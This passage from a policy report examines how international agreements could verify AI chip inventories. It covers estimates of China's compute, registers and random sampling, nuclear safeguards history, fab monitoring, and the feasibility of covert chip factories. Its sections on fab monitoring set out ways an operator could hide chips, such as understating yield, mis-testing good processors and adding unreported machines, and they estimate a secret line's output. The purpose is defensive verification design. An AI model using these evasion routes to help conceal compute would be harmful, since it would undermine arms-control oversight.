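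*China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) relayed a report that China's Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, which helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and gathered intelligence on the semiconductor supply chain. If the report is right, a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion is probably too high, because an intelligence agency can supply false identities and cover companies that an ordinary smuggler lacks. The true amount of smuggling would then be towards the upper end of the estimates or above it.

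### Two estimates of China's compute

In spring 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts tried to estimate all the compute available to China, and compared their results only after finishing. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the supply:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 |
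| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

His 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The largest item, cloud computing used by Chinese customers, is also the least certain, because cloud companies do not disclose how much they provide to those customers. It belongs in an estimate of what Chinese developers can do, but adding it to a world inventory would double-count chips already listed under the cloud companies that own them. Without it, about 1.8 million H100e remain. Adding Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100e to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China gives nearly the same figure, but the two totals are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch.

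In the second part, Nick Corvino worked from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that serving China's AI users takes 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this requires 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in operation at any moment, and divides:

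558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The demand estimate closely matches the supply estimate, but its last step multiplies everything by five because it assumes a share of 20%. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e. The demand estimate therefore suggests that the supply estimate is about the right size, but it is too imprecise to reveal an error of a million H100e in either direction.

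### What the law requires

Reports from the companies involved could replace much of this guesswork, but few laws require them. US export rules require sellers and later owners to get a licence before sending advanced chips to China. Sellers must also keep records of their exports. But these rules don't create an up-to-date list of where each chip is.

The United States briefly came closer to having a register of chips. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not create a register of chips.

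Several proposals would go further:

- **The Chip Security Act**, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.
- **A "know your customer" rule**, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, would make US cloud companies identify their foreign customers.
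- **The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet.

All three were still proposals in spring 2026, though Congress may have acted on the two bills since. Location checks would help most with smuggling. The other two measures address the million or so H100e that Chinese companies may be using abroad. ChinaTalk considers mandatory reporting the only way to get a reliable count of these. The international registries described in the previous section are also still proposals.

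### Checking a register by random sampling

Suppose that governments did create a register with the location of every chip. Inspectors could test it by drawing entries at random and asking to see the chips. The researcher Mauricio Baker gives a formula for one round of such checks:

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here *N* is the number of recorded chips, *M* is the number missing from their recorded locations, *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, and *n* is the number of checks. The reasoning is the same as in Shavit's design, except that inspectors check whether a chip is present rather than what it has computed.

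If 100,000 chips are missing from a register of 20 million, each random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a gap. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = log(0.1) ÷ log(0.995) ≈ 460

If only 10,000 chips are missing, the chance that a check finds one falls to 1 in 2,000, and inspectors need about 4,600 checks. Either number of checks is small compared with 20 million chips. Because a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, inspectors who want to detect missing compute should also sample powerful chips more often than weak ones.

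The formula assumes that honest owners' chips are all where the register lists them. If a fifth of the stock were still on its way to a data centre, as the estimate for the end of 2025 suggests, and the register listed only final destinations, 460 checks would find about 92 chips missing for innocent reasons. Inspectors would have to follow up every missing chip to find the few that had been diverted. Owners would therefore have to report each shipment, breakdown and disposal promptly.

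As in Shavit's design, sampling tests only recorded chips. A smuggled chip can still have an entry from when it was made, so a check can reveal that it is missing. Sampling cannot select a secretly made chip, because it has no entry.

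## Why does secret production mislead an inventory?

Suppose two countries each report making one million AI chips, and inspectors count the chips at every recorded location. One country made the million it reported but has since moved 20,000 of them to a hidden data centre. The other has left all its recorded chips in place but made another 100,000 in an unreported factory.

| | Diversion | Secret production |
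|---|---|---|
| Chips actually made | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Chips in the register | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chips that inspectors find | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gap that inspectors see | 20,000 | 0 |
| Chips actually hidden | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Inspectors catch the country that hid 20,000 chips but clear the one that secretly produced 100,000, because every entry in the second country's register matches a real chip in the right place. The register leaves out the 100,000 secret chips, so its total is too low.

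### Why more checks do not help

In the diversion case, each randomly chosen entry has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a missing chip. By the sampling formula in the previous section, 114 checks give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one. In the secret-production case, the chance is zero no matter how many entries they check.

Financial auditors have the same problem. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines every item. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company left out. The standard's remedy is to sample from a different source that would include the missing items. To find unrecorded sales,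 an auditor can start from shipping documents and look for each shipment in the sales records.

One way to check a chip inventory would be to trace a factory's purchases of silicon wafers or high-bandwidth memory to the recorded chips they went into. This could expose a secret producer whose suppliers keep honest records, but it would fail if the suppliers were secret too.

### What happens to the upper bound

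The subtraction in earlier sections starts from the number of chips ever made, for which an overseer in practice has to use recorded production. If nothing has been destroyed, the true figure is:

hidden chips = recorded chips that are missing + chips made in secret

Inspections measure the missing chips but not the secret ones, so the result of the subtraction is no longer an upper bound. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of chips with no known owner has the same weakness, because it covers only chips in their estimate of the world's supply. That estimate comes largely from company revenue, and a secret factory would not publish revenue figures. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also warns that secret production can make an account based on known chips misleading.

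The error also grows over time, whereas a hidden stock of old chips can only shrink. If the secret factory makes 100,000 chips a year, the country will have 500,000 hidden chips after five years, and inspectors will still see no gap.

The error may shrink as a share of the total. If the recorded stock grew 2.6-fold a year from one million chips, it would reach 6.8 million after two years. If the hidden stock grew from 100,000 to 300,000 over the same period, its share of all chips would fall from 9% to about 4%. As with old unregistered chips, the agreement's purpose determines whether the share or the absolute number matters more.

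### False assurance

A clean inspection can make governments more confident than they should be. Suppose that an analyst initially gives a 10% chance that a country has diverted 20,000 of its million chips and, independently, a 10% chance that it has a secret factory. Inspectors then make 114 random checks and find every chip in place. A diverter would have had a 10% chance of passing, so the analyst's new estimate for diversion is

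(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%

The estimated chance of a secret factory should stay at 10%, because a country that had one would have passed the inventory just as easily as an honest country. It may even have taken more care to keep its declared chips in order. If the inspectors announce only that the country "passed", other governments may relax about both dangers.

### Suspicion that an honest country cannot answer

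A third country that has made exactly a million chips and recorded them all would have the same inspection results as the secret producer. It can't prove that it has no secret factory, because even if it opens every factory it has, a rival can always reply that another one is well hidden.

Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has something by showing it, but proving that it has nothing takes a lot of varied evidence. They also say that one of the main purposes of verification is to let compliant states demonstrate their compliance. A state that accepts inspections but remains under suspicion gets much less out of the agreement. It may also suspect that others are cheating and start its own secret factory as insurance.

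The PCAOB standard covers both errors, accepting false books and rejecting true ones. It treats wrongful rejection mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further checks ordinarily lead the auditor to the right answer. But further checks may never settle an accusation that a secret factory exists somewhere in a large country.

An accusation of secret production is easier to answer when it is specific. Nobody can refute the claim that there is a factory somewhere, but if the accusation names a building, the government can let inspectors in within a day. If they find a furniture warehouse, that suspicion is gone.

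### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration *correct* if what it lists is true and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, correctness means that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material, and completeness means that it has no undeclared material or activities. In the opening example, the diverter's register is complete but no longer correct, while the secret producer's is incomplete even though everything it lists is true.

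In its first decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked whether what states reported was correct. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state reports its nuclear material, and inspectors check the report and then monitor the declared sites. The IAEA has since acknowledged that this approach rested on a "tacit assumption" that the state's first report was complete.

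Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, collects four explanations that experts give for this gap, though he notes that they usually cite little evidence:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them.
- They thought that most states would find it too difficult to build a nuclear fuel cycle of their own.
- Governments would not let inspectors go wherever they liked.
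- Inspectors had no good method for finding undeclared sites anyway.

The debate about chips includes expectations similar to the first two. Scher and Thiergart judge that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today. Both judgements may well be right for now. But the nuclear negotiators' view of the technical difficulty was also reasonable at the time, and according to Baker it soon stopped being true.

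### Iraq before 1991

Iraq signed the NPT, accepted inspections and came close to building a nuclear weapon anyway. Part of the secret programme operated in buildings next to the declared ones that inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Baker quotes a 1983 IAEA publication that called it "probable" that intelligence services would detect any significant undeclared facility.

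When inspectors returned to Iraq after the Gulf War, the declared highly enriched uranium fuel for its two research reactors appeared to be intact. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it dropped the plan when coalition bombs happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

Critics asked why the IAEA had never made spot checks elsewhere in Iraq. According to an account published by the IAEA, inspectors could not search a site on their own authority, and would have needed the backing of the agency's governing board, and possibly of the UN Security Council, to demand access.

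Even inspectors with far stronger powers did not get a complete picture quickly. The Security Council gave inspectors sweeping rights in Iraq after the war, but Iraq continued to withhold information. According to the IAEA, Iraq released more only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, a general and former minister, had arrived in Jordan and could reveal it to inspectors himself.

Iraq later became an example of the opposite error. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, but a later search found no active nuclear weapons programme. Harack and colleagues say Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. Governments had reason to distrust a regime that had lied before, but its obstruction was weak evidence of what it was hiding.

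### The Additional Protocol

According to the IAEA, its board reaffirmed from 1992 that safeguards had to cover both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations. The agency's staff then designed reforms. Some, such as wiping surfaces with a cloth to collect traces of nuclear material, needed no new legal authority. Others required a new agreement with each state, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997.

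A state with an Additional Protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state says it cannot provide access to a place, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. A chip agreement could copy this by having states declare chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and by letting inspectors visit suspicious buildings that a state has not declared.

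The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA. For states that have both agreements, the IAEA can conclude each year that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use or, more weakly, that all *declared* material did. For 2024, it drew the stronger conclusion for 75 of 137 such states and the weaker one for 61, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A 2026 statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still reported 75 states with the stronger conclusion and 63 under evaluation.

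Most of those 63 are presumably honest. The IAEA's wording lets it admit, without accusing anyone, that it has not established completeness. Baker explains that the agency may in theory report a state to the Security Council merely because it cannot verify the state's compliance. In practice, it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. A chip inspectorate would need similar restraint to avoid accusing nearly half its members.

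### North Korea, South Africa, Syria and Iran

The first inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement revealed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. US intelligence also pointed inspectors to undeclared sites. The case is encouraging for inspectors because checking declared material exposed undeclared processing. The discovery did not stop the programme, because diplomacy failed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and later built nuclear weapons.

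South Africa took the opposite course at about the same time, dismantling its own nuclear weapons and helping inspectors reconstruct what it had made. The IAEA concludes that nobody can effectively check whether a state's declaration is complete unless the state cooperates closely. This makes cheating hard to catch, but it means an honest state can clear its name by cooperating.

Inspectors may not identify a secret facility until years after it is destroyed, as happened in Syria. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA only afterwards that it had been a reactor. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Some of its evidence came from Syria's own explanations. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave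 the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. Baker concludes that reporting duties are useful even when a state lies, because detailed lies are easier to disprove.

Iran's case has lasted longest. Iran concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, and the IAEA began investigating claims of secret activity in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The agency then determined that Iran had deceived it for twenty years through a "policy of concealment" (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The undeclared work included enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Iran disclosed another enrichment plant only after reportedly learning that Western intelligence knew about it.

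More than two decades after inspectors began investigating Iran's nuclear activities, they were still trying to establish what it had done in the past. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) links three undeclared locations to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran, which denies seeking a weapon, stopped implementing its Additional Protocol in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). Even declared material has since become harder to account for. In November 2025, the agency's head said that Iran had not yet reported on the facilities hit by military attacks that June or on the nuclear material in them (IAEA, 2025).

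### How well the inspections worked

Baker reviewed this history for lessons about AI agreements. He found no known attempt in about fifty years to divert a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted tiny amounts. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount needed for one weapon, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

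Over the same period, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards, and the safeguards did not alert the IAEA. Inspectors investigated undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, they used special powers granted after its defeat. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of these four investigations.

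Careful accounting at declared sites plausibly pushed cheating elsewhere. If so, good chip accounting would make secret production more attractive, because it would close off the easier route of diverting recorded chips. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only four states and covers only the programmes that somebody discovered. Any secret plant that intelligence agencies missed is absent from the record, which makes the agencies look better at detection than they are.

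The Additional Protocol has a short record because, as far as Baker knows, no state has tried to build or operate a secret fuel-cycle facility while subject to one. The protocol may be a strong deterrent, or it may not have faced a serious test.

Relying on tips would also be awkward in an AI agreement between the United States and China. Each would be the other's main accuser and would have a motive to exaggerate. Intelligence agencies also don't have to share what they know. The IAEA treats a tip as a reason to investigate, so other governments can rely on its inspectors' findings without having to trust the intelligence agency that provided the tip.

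### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. Chips give off nothing comparable. A running data centre uses power and produces heat, but so do many other industrial sites, and chips stored in a warehouse do neither. If a state emptied a secret chip store before inspectors arrived, swabbing the floor would probably not reveal that chips had been there.

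Even if nuclear inspectors miss a secret weapons programme, about 300 sensor stations around the world can help detect a test, as they did with all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A secret AI training run causes no explosion for such stations to detect. A government with a new bomb also often wants others to know about it, since a secret weapon deters nobody, but a government with hidden chips could use an AI system trained on them without revealing how it was trained.

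Diverted nuclear material is also less immediately useful than a diverted AI chip. The IAEA inspects declared sites less often once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared facilities, because stolen uranium is of limited use without a hidden plant to process it. A diverted chip is ready to run, so chip inspectors would have to keep checking declared chips even if they were certain that no secret factory existed.

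Other differences favour chip inspectors. According to Baker, the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while the sources of nuclear material and the equipment for processing it are spread more widely. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is also far harder to hide than a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA sets at 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.3 litres of pure metal.

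The concentrated supply chain also helps inspectors check whether an inventory is complete. Baker reasons that if they know about every chipmaking machine and how much each one produces, no chips can be missing from the total. Inspectors can therefore search for hidden machines instead of hidden chips, and the machines are far fewer and much larger. A state could still understate what its declared machines produce, install unreported machines in a declared factory, or build an undeclared factory.

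## Can inspectors verify what a declared factory makes?

The operator of a declared fab could make secret chips by reporting all its machines but understating what they produce, or by running extra machines that inspectors don't know about. Baker describes a hypothetical verification system with checks for both. He offers it as evidence that reliable checks are possible, not as a policy recommendation. Most of its methods come from nuclear arms control.

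### Understated output

Baker would have inspectors install instruments on the chipmaking machines or on their power supply. A counter on a lithography machine could record each time a wafer passes through. Each wafer passes through many times, at least once per layer, so inspectors would divide the count by the number of passes per wafer. A power meter is cruder, because it shows that a machine is running but not what it is printing.

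Inspectors could also compare what the fab buys with what it reports making. If it buys 1,100 blank wafers and reports processing 1,000, it would have to explain the other 100. Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation, since fabs use some wafers to calibrate machines and scrap others partway through.

Baker's third check is to watch everything that leaves the site, around the clock. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at missile plants under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Processors are far easier to smuggle out. Six thousand bare processors, each 8 square centimetres in area and less than a millimetre thick, would take up about four litres, weigh about 9 kilograms and fit in a rucksack. Inspectors would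 therefore have to check people and parcels as well as lorries.

An operator could also report AI wafers as phone wafers, because the same machines can make both. Wafer counters would not expose this, but inspecting the finished wafers probably would, since a wafer holds about 60 large AI processors or several hundred phone processors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips midway through production, mainly to confirm that the chips contain any security features an agreement requires. The same sample would show what kind of chip the fab is making.

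### Why the yield matters

Even a perfect count of wafers does not give the number of working chips. Suppose that a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 60 processors on each, and reports a yield of 50% when the true yield is 60%:

| | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Processors on the wafers | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Working processors | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Defective processors | 30,000 | 24,000 |

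The purchase records and the machine counters would both confirm the 1,000 wafers, but 6,000 working processors would be missing from the books. In general:

hidden chips = wafers × chips per wafer × (true yield − reported yield)

The error grows with the size of the fab. An operator that reports a million working chips at a 50% yield has processed two million. If the true yield is 60%, it has hidden 200,000 working chips. Understating the yield by even one percentage point would hide 20,000, the number of H100s in the first section's example of a large training run.

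Inspectors are unlikely to estimate the yield this precisely from outside. By the approximation in the first section, an 8-square-centimetre processor has a yield of 50% at 0.087 defects per square centimetre and 60% at 0.064. Small process changes can cause a difference of that size, and yields normally rise as engineers tune a new process. Inspectors could check a smaller chip from the same production line, but a 1-square-centimetre chip would have yields of 92% and 94% at the same two defect rates, and an operator could easily explain away a gap of two points. Inspectors therefore need to account for the individual processors, including the defective ones.

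### Accounting for the rejects

Fabs already test each processor and save a map of which ones on the wafer work. If the results went straight from the test machine to inspectors, the operator could not change them afterwards, but the operator could still set the machine to fail good processors.

Inspectors could expose this quickly by retesting the rejects, if the good processors were still among them. In the example, 6,000 of the 30,000 supposed rejects work, or one in five. If inspectors retested 11 at random, they would have a 91% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.8¹¹). Since even a test machine nobody has tampered with makes occasional mistakes, they would then retest a few hundred more to see whether the share was near 20%.

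To use the 6,000 processors, an operator would have to take them out of the pile, and inspectors would then count only 24,000 rejects. The operator might fill the gap with scrap from another product, so inspectors would have to count the rejects and also check that a sample matched the declared design.

A rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement could make the reported yield almost irrelevant. It counts broken, defective and surplus AI chips as working until officials certify their destruction, and it bars anyone from salvaging parts from them without permission. The rule covers AI chips in general, but governments could also apply it to processors rejected at the fab. In the example, the record would start with 60,000 processors, and each would have to be registered as a chip or certified as scrap. An operator would gain nothing by rejecting good processors, because inspectors would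 watch their destruction.

The rule would also cover partly defective processors, because a processor that fails a customer's standard might still be good enough to train a model.

Baker would have inspectors attend the destruction and leave cameras running, since an operator could keep chips and claim to have melted them. He also suggests that owners could store old chips until they are obsolete before destroying them. Storage would work less well for rejects, because a working processor that was wrongly rejected is as good as any other new one. Manufacturers' engineers also study rejects to find out what went wrong, so they would have to do this under supervision and then return the pieces.

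Inspectors could also check a factory's output by comparing shipments of high-bandwidth memory with the number of AI chips that leave the packaging plant. If each chip carries eight stacks of memory, the 30,000 declared chips need 240,000 stacks and the 6,000 hidden ones need another 48,000. The comparison is most useful when the memory comes from a company in another country, because both companies would then have to falsify their records. Packaging ruins some processors and memory stacks, so inspectors would also have to verify that those were destroyed. The check would fail if the operator had a secret source of memory, and it would come too late if the operator stored bare processors to package after leaving the agreement.

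### Unreported machines

Baker would have inspectors search the fab, often at short notice, for machines that the operator has not declared. They would also compare the building with its declared plans to look for secret rooms, a check that nuclear inspectors call "design information verification". At the gates, they would look for chipmaking machines, machine parts and construction materials coming in.

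Inspectors should find it much easier to spot large machines entering a fab than chips leaving it. Machine parts are harder to track, because a fab constantly receives spares for legitimate repairs. Inspectors could check these deliveries against the fab's maintenance records and the sales records of the few toolmakers. For the most important suppliers, Baker suggests cameras and possibly permanent monitoring of the gates.

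If lithography is the bottleneck on the declared line, an operator could process more wafers by adding one hidden lithography machine, without building a complete secret line. Inspectors might detect this from the counters on the other machines, because more wafers would pass through etching than the declared lithography machines had printed. Wasil and colleagues suggest a coarser check, which uses a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output.

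Baker tentatively judges that several of his methods together could have at least a 90% chance of detecting any one attempted violation. These include the instruments on machines, the checks for unreported machines, inspections of registered chips and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed. He bases this judgement partly on how well similar methods worked in nuclear arms control. It is more convincing for wafers than for working chips, because instruments that count wafers cannot detect whether a factory has misreported the share of its chips that work.

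### What the proposals ask of fabs

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would monitor production from fabrication onward, including processors, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. A plant that could not feasibly be monitored would have to stop making AI chips until it could be, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate. But the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write, so Baker's older list is the more useful guide to what inspectors would do inside a fab.

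*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how states use AI chips. One of its goals is to verify that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Three of its six verification layers rely on devices attached to AI chips or features built into them, so these layers cannot directly monitor a chip that inspectors have never seen. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could help expose a dishonest fab, because diverting thousands of processors would probably require accomplices in testing, packaging and record-keeping. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A state that organised the fraud itself could choose loyal staff and threaten the rest.

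Harack and colleagues also focus on computation and propose special verification hardware for data centres. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, a few thousand hidden chips at each of several sites could matter, so inspectors could tolerate only a small error in each fab's count.

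### Trade secrets

Manufacturers could reasonably object that inspectors would learn how they make chips. Machine settings are valuable, customers' designs are confidential, and a fab's yield affects its costs and bargaining position. The concern would be greatest if the inspectors came from a rival country. Baker expects secrecy objections to inspections of chipmaking machines too, and thinks these inspections could be more disruptive and raise greater security concerns than examining finished chips.

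He answers that states have accepted similar risks before. They allowed inspectors and video cameras near sensitive designs for uranium centrifuges. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. A fab could likewise screen off its control panels while inspectors counted wafers. Wasil and colleagues also suggest limiting inspectors' access, although their example concerns AI training.

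These precautions would protect the machine settings better than the yield. Anyone who knows how many processors a fab made and how many it rejected can calculate the yield. Inspectors could keep the yield confidential and publish only the number of registered chips, but the manufacturer would have to trust them. Baker considers it unclear whether verification for AI can protect intellectual property as well as nuclear verification has.

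Leaks could also damage the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI chip manufacturing and require special approval for transfers of chipmaking equipment. An inspector who leaked a leading fab's methods could help another state build the kind of factory these rules are meant to prevent. This is a good reason to rely on counts and sealed instruments where possible, and to limit the number of people on the factory floor.

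### Lost production

Inspections would be expensive if a fab had to stop production for them. The IAEA takes a physical inventory at most nuclear facilities once a year, and plants usually shut down for it. At a large facility, this can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days. To estimate the cost of nuclear inspections, Baker assumes that plants lose an average of two days' production a year. For fabs, he assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could be much higher if they can't.

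TSMC's revenue was about $500 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so stopping all its fabs for two days for an inspection would delay or lose about $1 billion in sales. Inspectors would not need to stop them all, because many do not make AI chips. Even so, manufacturers would probably insist on permanent instruments and cameras, which would also mean fewer people and less dust in the clean rooms.

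Finding enough inspectors is less of a problem. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020, while the major chipmakers each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs when Baker wrote. Some private industries also already have permanent inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, so they are easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

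New fabs could be cheaper to monitor if engineers planned for inspections from the start. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already gives designers of nuclear facilities guidelines for this. TSMC's fabs under construction would be an obvious place to start, but many of its plants are in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty led by the United States and China. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent here too, since Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

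### From nuclear plants to fabs

Inspectors have used most of these methods elsewhere, though none of the precedents described here comes from a chip fab. The INF Treaty provides the model for monitoring gates, and the IAEA routinely checks building layouts and uses seals, cameras and sensors. Wasil and colleagues cite chemical weapons inspectors, who tour a plant, agree an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records.

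Fabs already count wafers, record test results and track batches, so much of the necessary data exists. But they collect it to improve production, and the people who run the system have no reason to falsify data they use themselves. An outside inspector would have to guard against a dishonest operator, but the instruments on machines in Baker's system and the full accounting of rejects described above still exist only as designs.

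Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans a violation and another works out how to catch it. A willing manufacturer could test this in practice by secretly setting aside a known number of working processors and challenging inspectors to find the discrepancy.

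## Could an advanced chip factory be kept secret?

Inspectors who count wafers in declared fabs learn nothing about undeclared ones. To find a secret fab, an overseer has to look for the things a fab needs and try to trace them to a site. Baker suggests watching for construction, checking the sales records of companies that supply fabs, and inspecting suspicious places. How well this would work depends on the fab's size, and a fab that matters for AI could be much smaller than a commercial plant.

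### What a fab needs, and the traces it leaves

| Need | Possible trace | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other machines | Orders, export licences, heavy shipments, installation crews | Older purchases and home-made machines may be missing from foreign records |
| Spare parts and servicing | Repeat orders, visits from toolmakers' engineers | Legitimate fabs need the same parts |
| Clean rooms | Vibration-proof foundations, large air-handling plant | Other factories look similar from above |
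| Power | A steady load, day and night | Many other industries run continuously |
| Water | Purification plant, chemical waste water | Chemical and drug factories have these too |
| Wafers, pure chemicals and gases | Suppliers' sales, regular deliveries | A small fab uses a tiny share of the market |
| Experienced engineers | Recruitment, unexplained job changes | Thousands of people know the older processes |
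| High-bandwidth memory | Sales by the three main makers | Old stocks, or a new domestic maker |
| Packaging | Special machines, shipments of bare processors | Plants that package other chips have similar machines |

Few companies sell lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, so a delivery that investigators cannot match to a known customer is a strong lead. Electricity records are a weak lead because they can reveal a heavy user but not what it makes. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants among the customers that draw a steady load.

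Raw materials are also hard to use for detecting a secret chip factory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that they are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. The world's fabs consume millions of large silicon wafers a month, so a thousand more or fewer would not stand out from ordinary changes in stock.

### What a small line could make

Suppose that a secret line processes 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each and a yield of 50%. In a year it makes

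1,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.5 = 360,000 working processors

Without EUV machines, the line would probably use a 7nm process. Nvidia's A100 is a reasonable stand-in for its product, because TSMC made it at 7nm and its processor measures about 8 square centimetres. By the conversion in the first section, an A100 counts as 0.315 H100e, so the line's yearly output is

360,000 × 0.315 ≈ 113,000 H100e

If packaging ruins a tenth of the processors, about 102,000 H100e remain. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and less than Huawei's estimated shipments in the last quarter of that year. But it is about five times the 20,000 H100s in this report's standard example of a large training run.

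These inputs are all assumptions, but some are safer than others. The figure of 60 processors per wafer is one of the safer ones because it depends mostly on geometry. A wafer 30 centimetres across has an area of 707 square centimetres, enough for 88 processors of 8 square centimetres each if none were lost at the round edge. A standard approximation for edge loss reduces this to about 65, so 60 is reasonable.

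The yield is much less certain. Using the first section's formula for random defects:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield | Processors a year | H100e a year, before packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 50% | 360,000 | 113,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 145,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 65,000 | 21,000 |

A new team without help from the toolmakers could easily start near the bottom of this table, especially if it has only DUV machines. Even then, it would make about 20,000 H100e in a year. Designers could recover some of the loss by making smaller processors, which are less likely to contain a defect, but they would then have to connect more of them.

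A newer processor could be worth more H100e than this conversion assumes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, export controls have kept SMIC at 7nm, and the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that Huawei's recent Ascend 950PR still lags behind the H100. One H100e per processor is therefore a generous upper limit, which would put the line's output at 360,000 H100e a year.

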